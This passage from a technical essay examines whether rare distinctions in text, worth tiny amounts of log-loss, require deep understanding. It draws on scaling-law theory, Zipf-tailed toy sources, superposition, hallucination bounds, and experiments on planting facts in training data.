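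Chess models also have faults that appear only when someone looks for them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for legal move sequences that would make a model predict an illegal move. They found such sequences for every model they tested, although some training methods and data sets made the models much more reliable.

The defense of the random-walk taxi model doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues' method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy version. Inserting a new location changed the next turn correctly for a similarly small share. The earlier probe had found the taxi's location in over 90% of cases, so these networks carry information about where the taxi is, at least on familiar routes. But they don't seem to use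 it as a map. They also represent the direction of the destination, with a typical error of about 25 degrees. On the routes they trained on, that direction and some local information were enough to make nearly every turn legal.

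## The view that the last small gains in loss require the most understanding

The taxi models trained on shortest paths made nearly every turn correctly without a usable map. The third view is that if training keeps lowering the loss after a model has learned everything easy, the model must learn harder things, and eventually it has to learn the map to get the remaining turns right. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made this argument about language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after the release of GPT-3.

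Branwen starts from the fact that people's writing depends on logic, causes and history even when it never mentions them. A model would have to account for all three to predict such writing perfectly. He describes training as a series of stages and gives rough figures for them, based on watching small networks learn, only as illustration.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
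|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter and the space are | about 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| How to seem human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

The first step requires almost no understanding and saves three bits. Later steps save less and take longer, because each new thing the model learns applies in fewer places. The remaining errors are rare, and the words that would have prevented them are often far back in the text. (Later measurements fit this: in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the loss on many English texts keeps falling as the model sees more context, out to at least 10,000 characters or so.)

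Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, which leaves a gap of a little over 0.4 bits. He writes that "the last bits are deepest", and he thinks this gap contains nearly everything we would call reasoning. To close it, a model has to predict that ice cream put in a freezer doesn't melt, track the schemes of a dozen people at a dinner, and choose words that move an essay toward its conclusion.

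### From pronouns to dead characters

One of Branwen's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because", followed by either "he" or "she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any human reader would notice a wrong pronoun. A model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender gives each pronoun a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit, while a model that always predicts the right one with certainty loses nothing. The sentence has 73 characters, so the first model's extra loss is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. If such choices occur at most once every 50 characters, the extra loss can't exceed 0.02 bits per character, the limit he gives.

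The ignorant model merges contexts that call for "he" with contexts that call for "she". If the two are equally common, this merge adds the maximum of 1 bit to the loss at every pronoun, but the average loss hardly changes.

Branwen then considers errors that add even less to the average loss, such as a model writing that someone is alive and, ten sentences later, that they are dead. He estimates that such errors account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, or less than 50 bits in a novel of 500,000 characters. Ten places where the model gave the right word 1/32 of the probability it should have would add up to 50 bits, and a reader might notice all ten.

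Branwen accepts the arithmetic behind the previous view, including its consequence that a model can score well and still lose track of a story. He adds that a distinction worth 0.0001 bits per character still lowers the loss, so a large enough model trained on enough text should learn it after learning the distinctions that lower the loss more. He expects the model to do this with general rules, because it couldn't memorize every case.

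He compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in jail, so a tiny improvement in a person's average decision may be worth a lot if it comes from handling one of those rare choices better.

This view is weak in one respect, because rare distinctions needn't be deep. A model can also reduce its loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit by learning a minor celebrity's middle name or a blogger's favorite expressions. Branwen gives this as one of his own reasons for doubt, since a model might keep absorbing facts and surface detail without ever getting to reasoning. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, describes something similar with unfiltered web text, from which a model learns forum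 styles and gossip long before any serious mathematics because the mathematics is so rare there.

According to the same essay, good models often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics than on random web pages. Mathematical text is predictable to anyone who understands the reasoning, whereas random web pages are full of names and digressions that nobody could foresee. Loss on a text is therefore a poor guide to how much understanding the text requires.

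### The human benchmark

Branwen wrote that if a model predicted every string as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that the model understood everything. Experiments have since shown that we can't tell from the average loss whether a model has reached this point. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), people and models predicted the same web text. The people did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, though nobody would conclude that GPT-2-large understood the text better.

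Branwen acknowledges in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that something is "clearly missing" from the simple account of prediction, and suggests that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter more.

An average loss can hide rare failures. Suppose a model beats a person by 0.05 bits per character on most text because it knows more names and is better at judging which synonym a writer will pick. Once every thousand characters, though, it fails to follow the plot and loses 5 bits more than the person does. These failures add 0.005 bits per character to its average loss, so the model is still ahead by about 0.045. Branwen's original condition would apply only if the model also did as well as the person in those rare places.

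### A sliver too small to reach

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft. Nostalgebraist agreed that the loss would keep falling as models grew, perhaps to the entropy rate, and that a model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large share of human abilities. But nostalgebraist questioned how soon those abilities would come, because most of the ones people care about might be in "the very last tiny sliver of loss", which no affordable increase in scale would reach.

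A gain this small might also be too small to measure in the average loss. Suppose that two models' losses on the same token typically differ by half a bit in either direction. Showing that one model is better by 0.0001 bits on average, with the gap at twice its standard error, would take about 100 million independent tokens. A gap of a millionth of a bit would take about a trillion. The ability itself can still be measured, since a few hundred questions about which characters are dead would distinguish a model that keeps track from one that guesses.

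Nostalgebraist planned a section called "pancakes" on a related idea from Sharma and Kaplan (2020). In this picture, all texts are points in a space, and together they form a shape that is wide in some directions and very thin in others, like a pancake. A model could remove most of its loss by learning the wide directions, after which progress might slow. If the thin directions contain the high-level abilities, only a model with very large capacity would learn those abilities.

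In the draft, nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would make the same kinds of mistakes less often, without becoming smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. One GPT-3 sample in the draft is a plot summary in which Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books, dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. Nostalgebraist expected the next model to do this "a little less often". They published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, and added that they no longer fully endorsed all of it. One added note mentions early results from a large set of tests, in which some abilities had appeared quite suddenly as models grew.

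The forecast was wrong about the models of 2026, which prove new theorems and write entire codebases. It is less clear whether the objection about the last small gains in loss was also wrong, because developers produced those models only partly by lowering loss on ordinary text.

### Does a lower loss bring more ability?

Researchers can examine part of the question by studying *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model only predicts text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log-loss in bits.) They cite 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, according to which models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. This supports Branwen's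 view, since it suggests that models can't easily lower their loss in ways that leave their abilities unchanged.

This doesn't mean anyone can predict how a further drop in loss will affect a model's abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The two findings are compatible because an ability might depend only on the loss and still stay near zero until the loss is very low, which is what nostalgebraist was worried about.

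Models with lower loss do not always do better on tasks, however. *Weight decay* is a setting that keeps the numbers inside a network small. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the weight decay value with the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best results on later tasks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a new network design called Keel did better on tasks than a standard design that had a slightly lower training loss.

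Such exceptions are to be expected because loss is an average. Two models can have the same loss but make errors in different contexts, although models trained on the same data will often make similar errors.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-N, a method in which a model answers a question N times and a checker picks the best answer. The method's success depends on how often the model makes a good answer so improbable that N tries are unlikely to produce it, and average log-loss leaves this out. The paper measures it with the *coverage profile*, the share of answers in the data to which the model gives less than about 1/N of their true probability.

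Suppose two models answer questions that each have one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 every time. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of questions and about one in a billion (2⁻³⁰) on the rest. Both models lose 3 bits per question on average. With one try per question, A is right on 12.5% of questions and B on 90%. With 100 tries per question, A finds the right answer almost every time, while B still finds it on only about 90% of questions.

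When Chen and colleagues trained models to solve problems about graphs, the loss fell steadily but coverage sometimes got worse. When N, the number of tries, was large, coverage predicted success better than loss did. They also prove that the share of badly covered answers is at most D/ln(N/e), where D is the KL divergence over a whole answer in nats. This limit can be very loose. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token over a 500-token answer gives D = 5, so with 1,000 tries up to 85% of answers could be badly covered.

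Their main result, which is more favorable to pretraining, is that coverage can improve faster than the loss and doesn't necessarily get worse as answers get longer. Predicting text can therefore prepare a model to find rare good answers even when its loss over a whole answer is still large.

### Why the successes of 2026 are not a clean test

Branwen's claim is about a model that keeps getting better at predicting a fixed body of text. Developers no longer build their best models this way. They choose text that contains far more mathematics and code than the web does, so that models learn these subjects sooner. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, simply scaling up models on web text has played a fairly small part in recent progress, and training now consists mainly of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned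 a reward.

Reinforcement learning weights errors very differently from log-loss. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 if it got any move wrong.

If a model finds each right move with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, it solves a five-move puzzle 59% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.99 raises its success rate to 95%. In pretraining, the same improvement lowers the loss by about 0.14 bits per decisive move. If such a move comes once in 1,000 tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.00014 bits per token. A distinction in nostalgebraist's sliver can therefore determine most of the reward.

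Pretraining still matters a great deal. Models with lower loss on ordinary games also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and puzzles solved had a magnitude of 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics. This is some of the best evidence for Branwen's side, because lower loss on ordinary positions went with better play in difficult ones. But the models with lower loss were larger or had trained for longer, and had probably improved at everything, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the last small gains.

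Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. On one view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes, it mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The evidence is that a model with only pretraining often matches one trained with reinforcement learning if it gets many tries at each problem. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), success over several tries before reinforcement learning predicted success afterward well.

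The chess results are more mixed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of right moves that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the largest gains where pretraining had included a few difficult problems, and little gain where it had included many.

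After pretraining, lower text loss and better reasoning can conflict. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. This lowered the loss on unseen text in all eight setups but usually made the models worse at reasoning.

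## Whether many rare distinctions add up to a large cost

Dropping one rare distinction hardly affects a predictor's log-loss, but a predictor of natural text may drop many millions of them. Whether the total effect stays small depends on the *tail*, which is all the rare distinctions taken together.

If the tail is light, the first view is largely right, because a predictor can ignore every distinction below some frequency and stay close to the best possible score. Ron and colleagues could guarantee this for their context trees because they assumed that only a limited number of contexts matter. If the tail is heavy, each omission still adds a negligible amount of log-loss, but together the omissions can make up nearly all the remaining excess. Training then keeps rewarding a model for learning rarer and rarer distinctions, as Branwen expects, but a model with an excellent score can still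 lack an enormous number of them, as the second view holds.

### A source made of facts

The *Santa Fe process* is a toy source for which this total is easy to calculate. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) describes it as a stream of statements about an endless list of facts. Each fact is a single bit, fixed by a single fair coin toss. Each token names a fact k and gives its bit, so repeated statements of a fact always agree. The source picks fact k with probability p_k, which is proportional to k^(−a) for some a greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a power law, known as Zipf's law, with a ≈ 1.

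Nobody can predict which fact comes next, which gives an entropy rate of about 8.45 bits per token for a = 1.25. A predictor without fact k merges the contexts in which k's bit was 0 with those in which it was 1. It therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each value, and its log-loss is one bit higher whenever k comes up. This adds p_k bits per token to its average log-loss.

Suppose a predictor has learned the million most common facts. With a = 1.25, learning the next one would lower its log-loss by about 7 billionths of a bit per token. All the missing facts together add about 0.03 bits per token, four million times as much. Halving that excess would take 16 times as many facts, and getting it below 0.001 bits would take about 570 billion. But with only the first million facts, the predictor's log-loss is already within 0.4% of the best possible.

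These figures depend heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. The table assumes in each row that the predictor knows the million commonest facts.

| a | Value of the next fact, in billionths of a bit | Cost of all missing facts, in bits per token | Facts needed to halve that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 | 0.24 | 1,024 million |
| 1.25 | 6.9 | 0.028 | 16 million |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.0008 | 4 million |
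| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 | 2 million |

With a = 2, a predictor can ignore the tail. With a = 1.1, missing the tail adds a quarter of a bit per token to the loss, although no single missing fact adds more than 24 billionths of a bit. A tail can also be far lighter than any of these. For example, if each fact were half as common as the one before, the next fact would always account for half of everything missing.

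### How much text it takes

So far the predictor simply knows the commonest facts. A real one has to learn them from a text, where a rare fact may never come up. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that memorizes every example and makes an error only on a feature it has never seen. (Dębowski points out that Hutter had rediscovered the Santa Fe process.) After n examples, feature k is still unseen with probability (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected error is

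Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n, summed over features k.

After n examples, features much more common than one in n have almost certainly appeared, so nearly all the error comes from features with a frequency of about one in n or lower. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent a, the error falls as n^(−(a−1)/a).

With a = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so halving the excess takes 32 times as much text. After a million tokens, the learner still loses about 0.068 bits per token to facts that haven't appeared in its text. It needs about 95 million tokens to match the predictor that stores the million most common facts. By then about 3.3 million different facts have appeared, rather than just a million, because a random text contains many rare facts and lacks some more common ones.

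Hutter also calculated how the error falls when feature frequencies don't follow Zipf's law. If there are m equally common features and no others, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies themselves fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/n, which is also a power law, so a power law in the loss is weak evidence of a Zipf tail. The size of the exponent is more informative. Experiments on neural networks usually give data exponents below one half, and Hutter conjectures that explaining such small exponents requires data of unbounded complexity, which no model with a fixed number of parameters can capture in full.

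### From facts to skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends this picture from facts to everything a network might learn. It assumes that prediction depends on separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, each of which a network either has or lacks. It also assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is needed follows a power law. If the frequency p_k of the kth quantum is proportional to k^(−a), a network that has learned the first n quanta has an excess log-loss proportional to n^(−(a−1)), as in the Santa Fe process.

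Two further assumptions turn this into a forecast for real networks.

- **Size.** If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N. The excess then falls as N^(−(a−1)).
- **Data.** If a network needs some fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the rarest one it can learn has a frequency inversely proportional to the amount of data D. The excess then falls as D^(−(a−1)/a), with the same exponent that Hutter found.

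For a = 1.25, the exponents are 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data. Doubling the parameters therefore removes 16% of the excess, and doubling the data removes 13%, provided that the other isn't the bottleneck.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Part of the input identifies the subtask, and the rest is 100 random bits. The answer is whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and each subtask uses a different set of three. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.4. Small networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, common ones before rare ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve, at least for data built this way.

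The evidence from language models is much weaker. The researchers measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest most tokens depend on many quanta at once, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

They also tried to count the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways if it trained on them. The tokens in one group continued a numerical sequence. If group sizes reflect the frequencies of quanta, their slope against rank on a logarithmic plot should be −a. The measured slope was −1.24, while the loss curve implied −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

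That difference is bigger than it looks, because halving the excess takes about 4,000 times as many parameters at a slope of −1.08 but only about 18 times as many at −1.24. The −1.08 is also doubtful because it comes from a fit that includes no entropy rate and so treats the whole loss as removable. When Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov added a constant for the irreducible loss in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the exponent nearly doubled, which would move the expected slope to about −1.16, closer to −1.24. But the groups contain only things that the smallest model already predicted well, so they provide little evidence about the rare skills in the tail.

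The model also assumes that quanta are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes this assumption because skills can build on one another. In an artificial language with hierarchical rules, a network may need many examples before it can infer the lowest level of rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes the resulting learning curve as S-shaped. A skill that others depend on could reduce the loss far more than its own frequency suggests.

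### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Dębowski reaches similar exponents without assuming anything about how networks learn. His argument has four steps, which the Santa Fe process illustrates.

1. **Zipf's law.** The frequency of fact k is proportional to k^(−a).
2. **Heaps' law.** The number of different facts in a text of t tokens then grows as t^β, with β = 1/a. For a = 1.25, a million tokens mention about 85,000 different facts, and ten times as much text mentions 6.3 times as many. (*Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) already contains a version of this result.)
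3. **Hilberg's hypothesis.** Each first mention of a fact contains one bit that the earlier text couldn't predict. The total loss over t tokens therefore exceeds t times the entropy rate by an amount that also grows as t^β. It never levels off, so the past-future information E is infinite.
4. **Neural scaling.** The excess on the next token is the rate at which this total grows, which is proportional to t^(−(1−β)).

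The last step applies to a much wider class of sources and predictors, and gives lower bounds on the loss when either text or memory is limited. If the total excess grows at least as fast as t^β, then in the long run no learning method can make the loss fall faster than a power law with exponent 1 − β in the amount of text, or (1 − β)/β in the amount of information the model stores.

Measurements with a compression program put β at about 0.8 for text in many languages, so the limits are 0.2 and 0.25. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues reported exponents within these limits, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. But when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, they got about 0.37 and 0.35, both above the limits. If parameter count is a fair measure of stored information, exponents this large can't continue indefinitely for a source with β =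 0.8. Either the loss will fall more slowly at larger scales, or 0.8 is too high, perhaps because the compression program itself learns slowly.

Branwen's worry that rare distinctions needn't be deep applies to the Santa Fe process, where the missing facts are independent coin tosses that no reasoning could supply. Dębowski allows that real text may be similar, because its endless supply of new information could be the arbitrary forms of words rather than knowledge about the world. If so, the last small reductions in loss would mostly require memorizing more words, but if the new information is knowledge about the world, they might require something like Branwen's deeper understanding.

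### Too little room or too few examples

A predictor can lack a fact because it has no room for it or because it has hardly ever seen it, and the average loss doesn't show which. In the Santa Fe process, a predictor with a million bits of capacity that has read an endless text has an excess loss of about 0.028 bits per token. So does a predictor with unlimited capacity that has read 95 million tokens. More capacity would help only the first, and more text would help only the second. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) emphasizes that reading the same text again adds no new facts. It uses the quantization model to derive a single law in which parameters and unique data jointly limit how many skills a model learns.

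When examples are scarce, one can estimate how much log-loss the tail adds without knowing which facts are in it. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement concerns a fact that has never appeared. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing is the share of statements so far whose fact appears only once. It works because, if the order of the statements is random, the last statement is as likely as any other to be the only mention of its fact.

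After a million tokens of the Santa Fe process with a = 1.25, about 68,000 facts have appeared exactly once. They account for 6.8% of the tokens, which matches the excess loss of 0.068 bits, and for about 80% of the distinct facts in the text. As the text grows, their share of the tokens falls but their share of the distinct facts does not, so most of the facts a learner knows are always ones it has seen only once.

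In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use the missing mass to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods. Suppose that 5% of statements in new text concern facts that were not in the training data. A *calibrated* model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must then give about 5% of its probability to such statements. But nothing in its training shows which of them are true. False possibilities usually far outnumber true ones, so when the model generates text, nearly all of that 5% goes to falsehoods.

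They prove that, with 99% probability, the rate of false statements is at least the share of single mentions, minus the model's miscalibration and two correction terms. The first correction shrinks as the amount of data grows. The second is 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. That ratio is tiny for statements about who ate what and where, but a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the correction is 300/364, or about 0.82. The bound is then usually too weak to guarantee any false statements about birthdays.

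In the sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) fix this. They add questions and the answer "I don't know", and replace the 300 with a 2. Suppose a model trains on 100 million birthday questions with their answers, and 20% of the questions are about people who appear in no other question. If the model is calibrated in the sense they define, it must give false answers at least 18% of the time. They also prove that some efficient method can keep the rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

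No single birthday in this example noticeably affects the average loss, but together the rare ones produce a false answer about one time in five. The bound applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles that appear many times in its training data. They suggest that limited capacity could cause the invented references. If so, giving the model access to a database could help, even if the database held only the model's training data.

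Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid false statements entirely if it looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know". Minimizing log-loss naturally tends to produce calibrated models, because a model that gives some answers too much or too little probability could lower its loss by adjusting those probabilities. Developers can train a model further to admit ignorance, but this may make it worse at predicting text.

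### Power laws without a tail

Hutter, Michaud and Dębowski all derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, in which all nodes have roughly the same number of links, and trained small transformers to predict random walks on it. A walk's next step depends only on the current node, and no transition is much rarer than the others. The loss still followed a power law, which fitted far better than an exponential curve. If the loss depended only on how many equally common pieces a network had learned, it should have fallen quickly to its minimum once the network had learned them all.

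Part of the reason may be that the network has to estimate probabilities as well as learn which steps are possible. Estimates from limited data are never exact, so even counting transitions would leave an excess loss proportional to 1/D. But the networks' excess loss fell more slowly with data, with an exponent of about 0.75, which counting doesn't explain. It also fell as a power of network size, with an exponent of about 1.03.

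The exponents for language were smaller, at roughly 0.35 to 0.5 for size and 0.4 to 0.5 for data. So the experiment shows that a smooth power law doesn't prove a heavy tail, but leaves open whether a heavy tail explains why language models improve so slowly. The researchers add that their random-graph results depended on careful tuning, and that changing the range of a fit can change the exponent considerably.

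Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer a different mechanism in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. A network represents features of its input as directions in a space with a limited number of dimensions, called the network's width. It can give the most common features a dimension each and ignore the rest, or it can use *superposition*, representing many more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

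They trained a toy network to reconstruct its input and used the training settings to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the Santa Fe process, and it followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. In a network of width m, two feature directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. With a = 1.25, halving the loss takes 16 times the width if the network ignores rare features, but only twice the width if it represents them with overlapping directions.

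Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The directions for different tokens overlapped by about the expected amount, and the width-dependent part of the loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This is good evidence that language models don't ignore rare tokens. But the comparison treats each token as a feature, and a vocabulary has only tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model could represent all of them and still have no room for most of the facts that texts state with them.

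(A further rival is that more data lets a model use text from further back, from which Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent.)

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts imply different distributions of the remaining loss across tokens. An average excess of 0.03 bits per token could come from 1-bit errors on 3% of tokens, as missing facts would produce, or from errors of about 0.03 bits on every token, which is closer to what interference would produce. Both patterns give the same average, so distinguishing them requires looking at the losses on individual tokens.

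*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tries to separate the loss in this way. It considers three explanations for the power law: the general course of training, a power law in each token's loss, and different tokens being learned at different points. It favors the third, as its title indicates. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who divided the loss among groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

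Sudden improvements fit the quantization model, but they don't show that the improvements follow a Zipf distribution or that the rarest come last. Michaud and colleagues also warn that an apparent jump in one token's loss could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size. Some high losses come from tokens that nobody could predict, so an experimenter needs the true probabilities to tell how much of the loss a better model could remove.

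A cleaner test would plant Santa Fe facts in a training text at known frequencies, with even the rarest mentioned often enough to be learned. One could then train models of several widths, several times each, and measure the excess loss on each fact. If limited capacity forces a model to omit rare facts, the excess loss should be near zero above some frequency and near 1 bit below it, and that threshold should fall as the models get wider. If interference is responsible, the excess loss should shrink on facts of all frequencies together as the models get wider.

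Repeating the experiment with equally common facts would sharpen the contrast. The loss of a model that omits whole facts should fall linearly with the number of facts it has room for, reaching zero when it has learned them all. With strong superposition, the loss should still fall roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

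## Whether trained networks drop the cheapest distinctions first

A language model has the capacity to store only some of the distinctions in its training text. If training uses that capacity well, the model should keep the distinctions that save the most log-loss per bit of capacity and leave out the rest. Context-tree algorithms have a similar rule built in, but neural networks don't, so only experiments can show whether networks behave this way. Experiments with planted facts fit the prediction well. Experiments on hidden structure fit it only if we don't calculate the savings for each context separately.

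### Loss saved per bit

Suppose an isolated fact takes H bits to store and comes up at a fraction f of tokens. A predictor without it incurs H extra bits of loss each time, or fH bits per token on average. Storing the fact therefore reduces loss by f bits per token for each bit of capacity, however large H is. A birth date takes more capacity than an equally frequent yes-or-no fact, but storing it reduces loss by proportionally more. A model should therefore store the most frequent facts first.

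Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this saving with what the same capacity could do elsewhere. A share r of their training text comes from a collection of equally common facts, and the rest comes from the web. Each fact has frequency p within the collection, so its frequency in the whole text is rp. Let F(M) be the lowest loss on web text that M bits of capacity allow, and F′(M) its slope. One more bit for web text lowers the total loss by (1 − r)|F′(M)|, while one more bit for facts lowers it by rp. The best learner fills its capacity as one would fill a knapsack, starting with the items that have the highest value for their weight. It stores facts only if

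rp > (1 − r) · |F′(M)|.

A small model still lacks common patterns of the language, so |F′(M)|, the reduction in web-text loss from one more bit of capacity, is large. Below a certain capacity, each bit reduces loss more when used for web text than for the facts, so the best possible learner stores none of the facts. Above that capacity, it uses each additional bit for facts until it has stored them all. If the text contained only equally common facts, there would be no threshold.

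Loss on web text roughly follows a power law, F(M) = C + A·M^(−α), whose slope has size αA·M^(−α−1). If we ignore the factor 1 − r, the minimum frequency at which the model learns a fact is then proportional to 1/M^(1+α). Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.28, so a model with ten times the capacity should learn facts that are about 19 times as rare.

Frequency determines the order in which a network drops distinctions only if each distinction takes up capacity in proportion to the loss it saves. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear model, contexts with several plausible next tokens take more parameters to store. So two merges can add the same log-loss but free different amounts of capacity.

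### Biographies mixed with web text

To test the threshold, Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote biographies in varied wording, mixed them with web text, and trained Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about it with exactly the right words.

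With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% when they made up 40%. Although these shares are large, they are divided among many people. When 320,000 biographies fill 20% of the text, only about one token in 1.6 million belongs to any given person.

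At the 20% share, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The model had enough capacity to store the facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the capacity of language models at about 2 bits of facts per parameter, with some estimates as high as 3.6, so this model could store about 140 million bits. Even if each of the five attributes had a million equally likely values, all the biographies together would take only 32 million bits. On the knapsack account, the model learned none of them because each bit of capacity reduced loss more when used for web text.

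However, it is hard to tell a network that learns very slowly from one that will never learn. As Gu and colleagues lowered the share of biographies from 80% to 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster, and at 25% it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted.

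If the threshold applies to the frequency of each fact, removing some facts should help a model learn the others, and it did. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies when trained on all of them. When the researchers kept a random quarter and left the biographies' total share of the text unchanged, it learned 23.5% of the original set, or nearly all of what remained. Keeping 56% raised this to 40% of the original set. Keeping 62.5% made each biography too rare again, and accuracy fell to near zero.

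Shorter wording has the same effect, because more mentions of a fact fit into the same number of tokens. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. When the added text was a tenth as long as the original biographies, models learned about four times as many facts. When it was three tenths as long, they learned about twenty times as many.

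Gu and colleagues also checked how the threshold depends on model size. They gave 10,000 biographies unequal frequencies and found the rarest group each model could learn. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. The fit was worse in the main runs, where going from 70 to 410 million parameters lowered the threshold per person by a factor of about three instead of the predicted factor of nearly ten. Training time may explain part of the gap, since the larger model was trained on each biography about 100 times and the smaller one about 300 times.

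### Skewed and uniform frequencies

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the best use of capacity when facts differ in frequency, as real facts do. In its analysis, a model can store a piece of knowledge more or less precisely. If each bit given to a piece halves its remaining loss, the best learner always gives the next bit to the piece with the highest frequency times remaining loss. All the stored pieces then contribute equally to the total loss. A piece that would contribute less than this level with no bits stored gets none. A piece eight times as common as the rarest one worth storing gets three bits.

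As capacity grows, the level falls below rarer and rarer pieces. If the pieces' frequencies follow a power law, the total loss does too, as in Michaud and colleagues' model.

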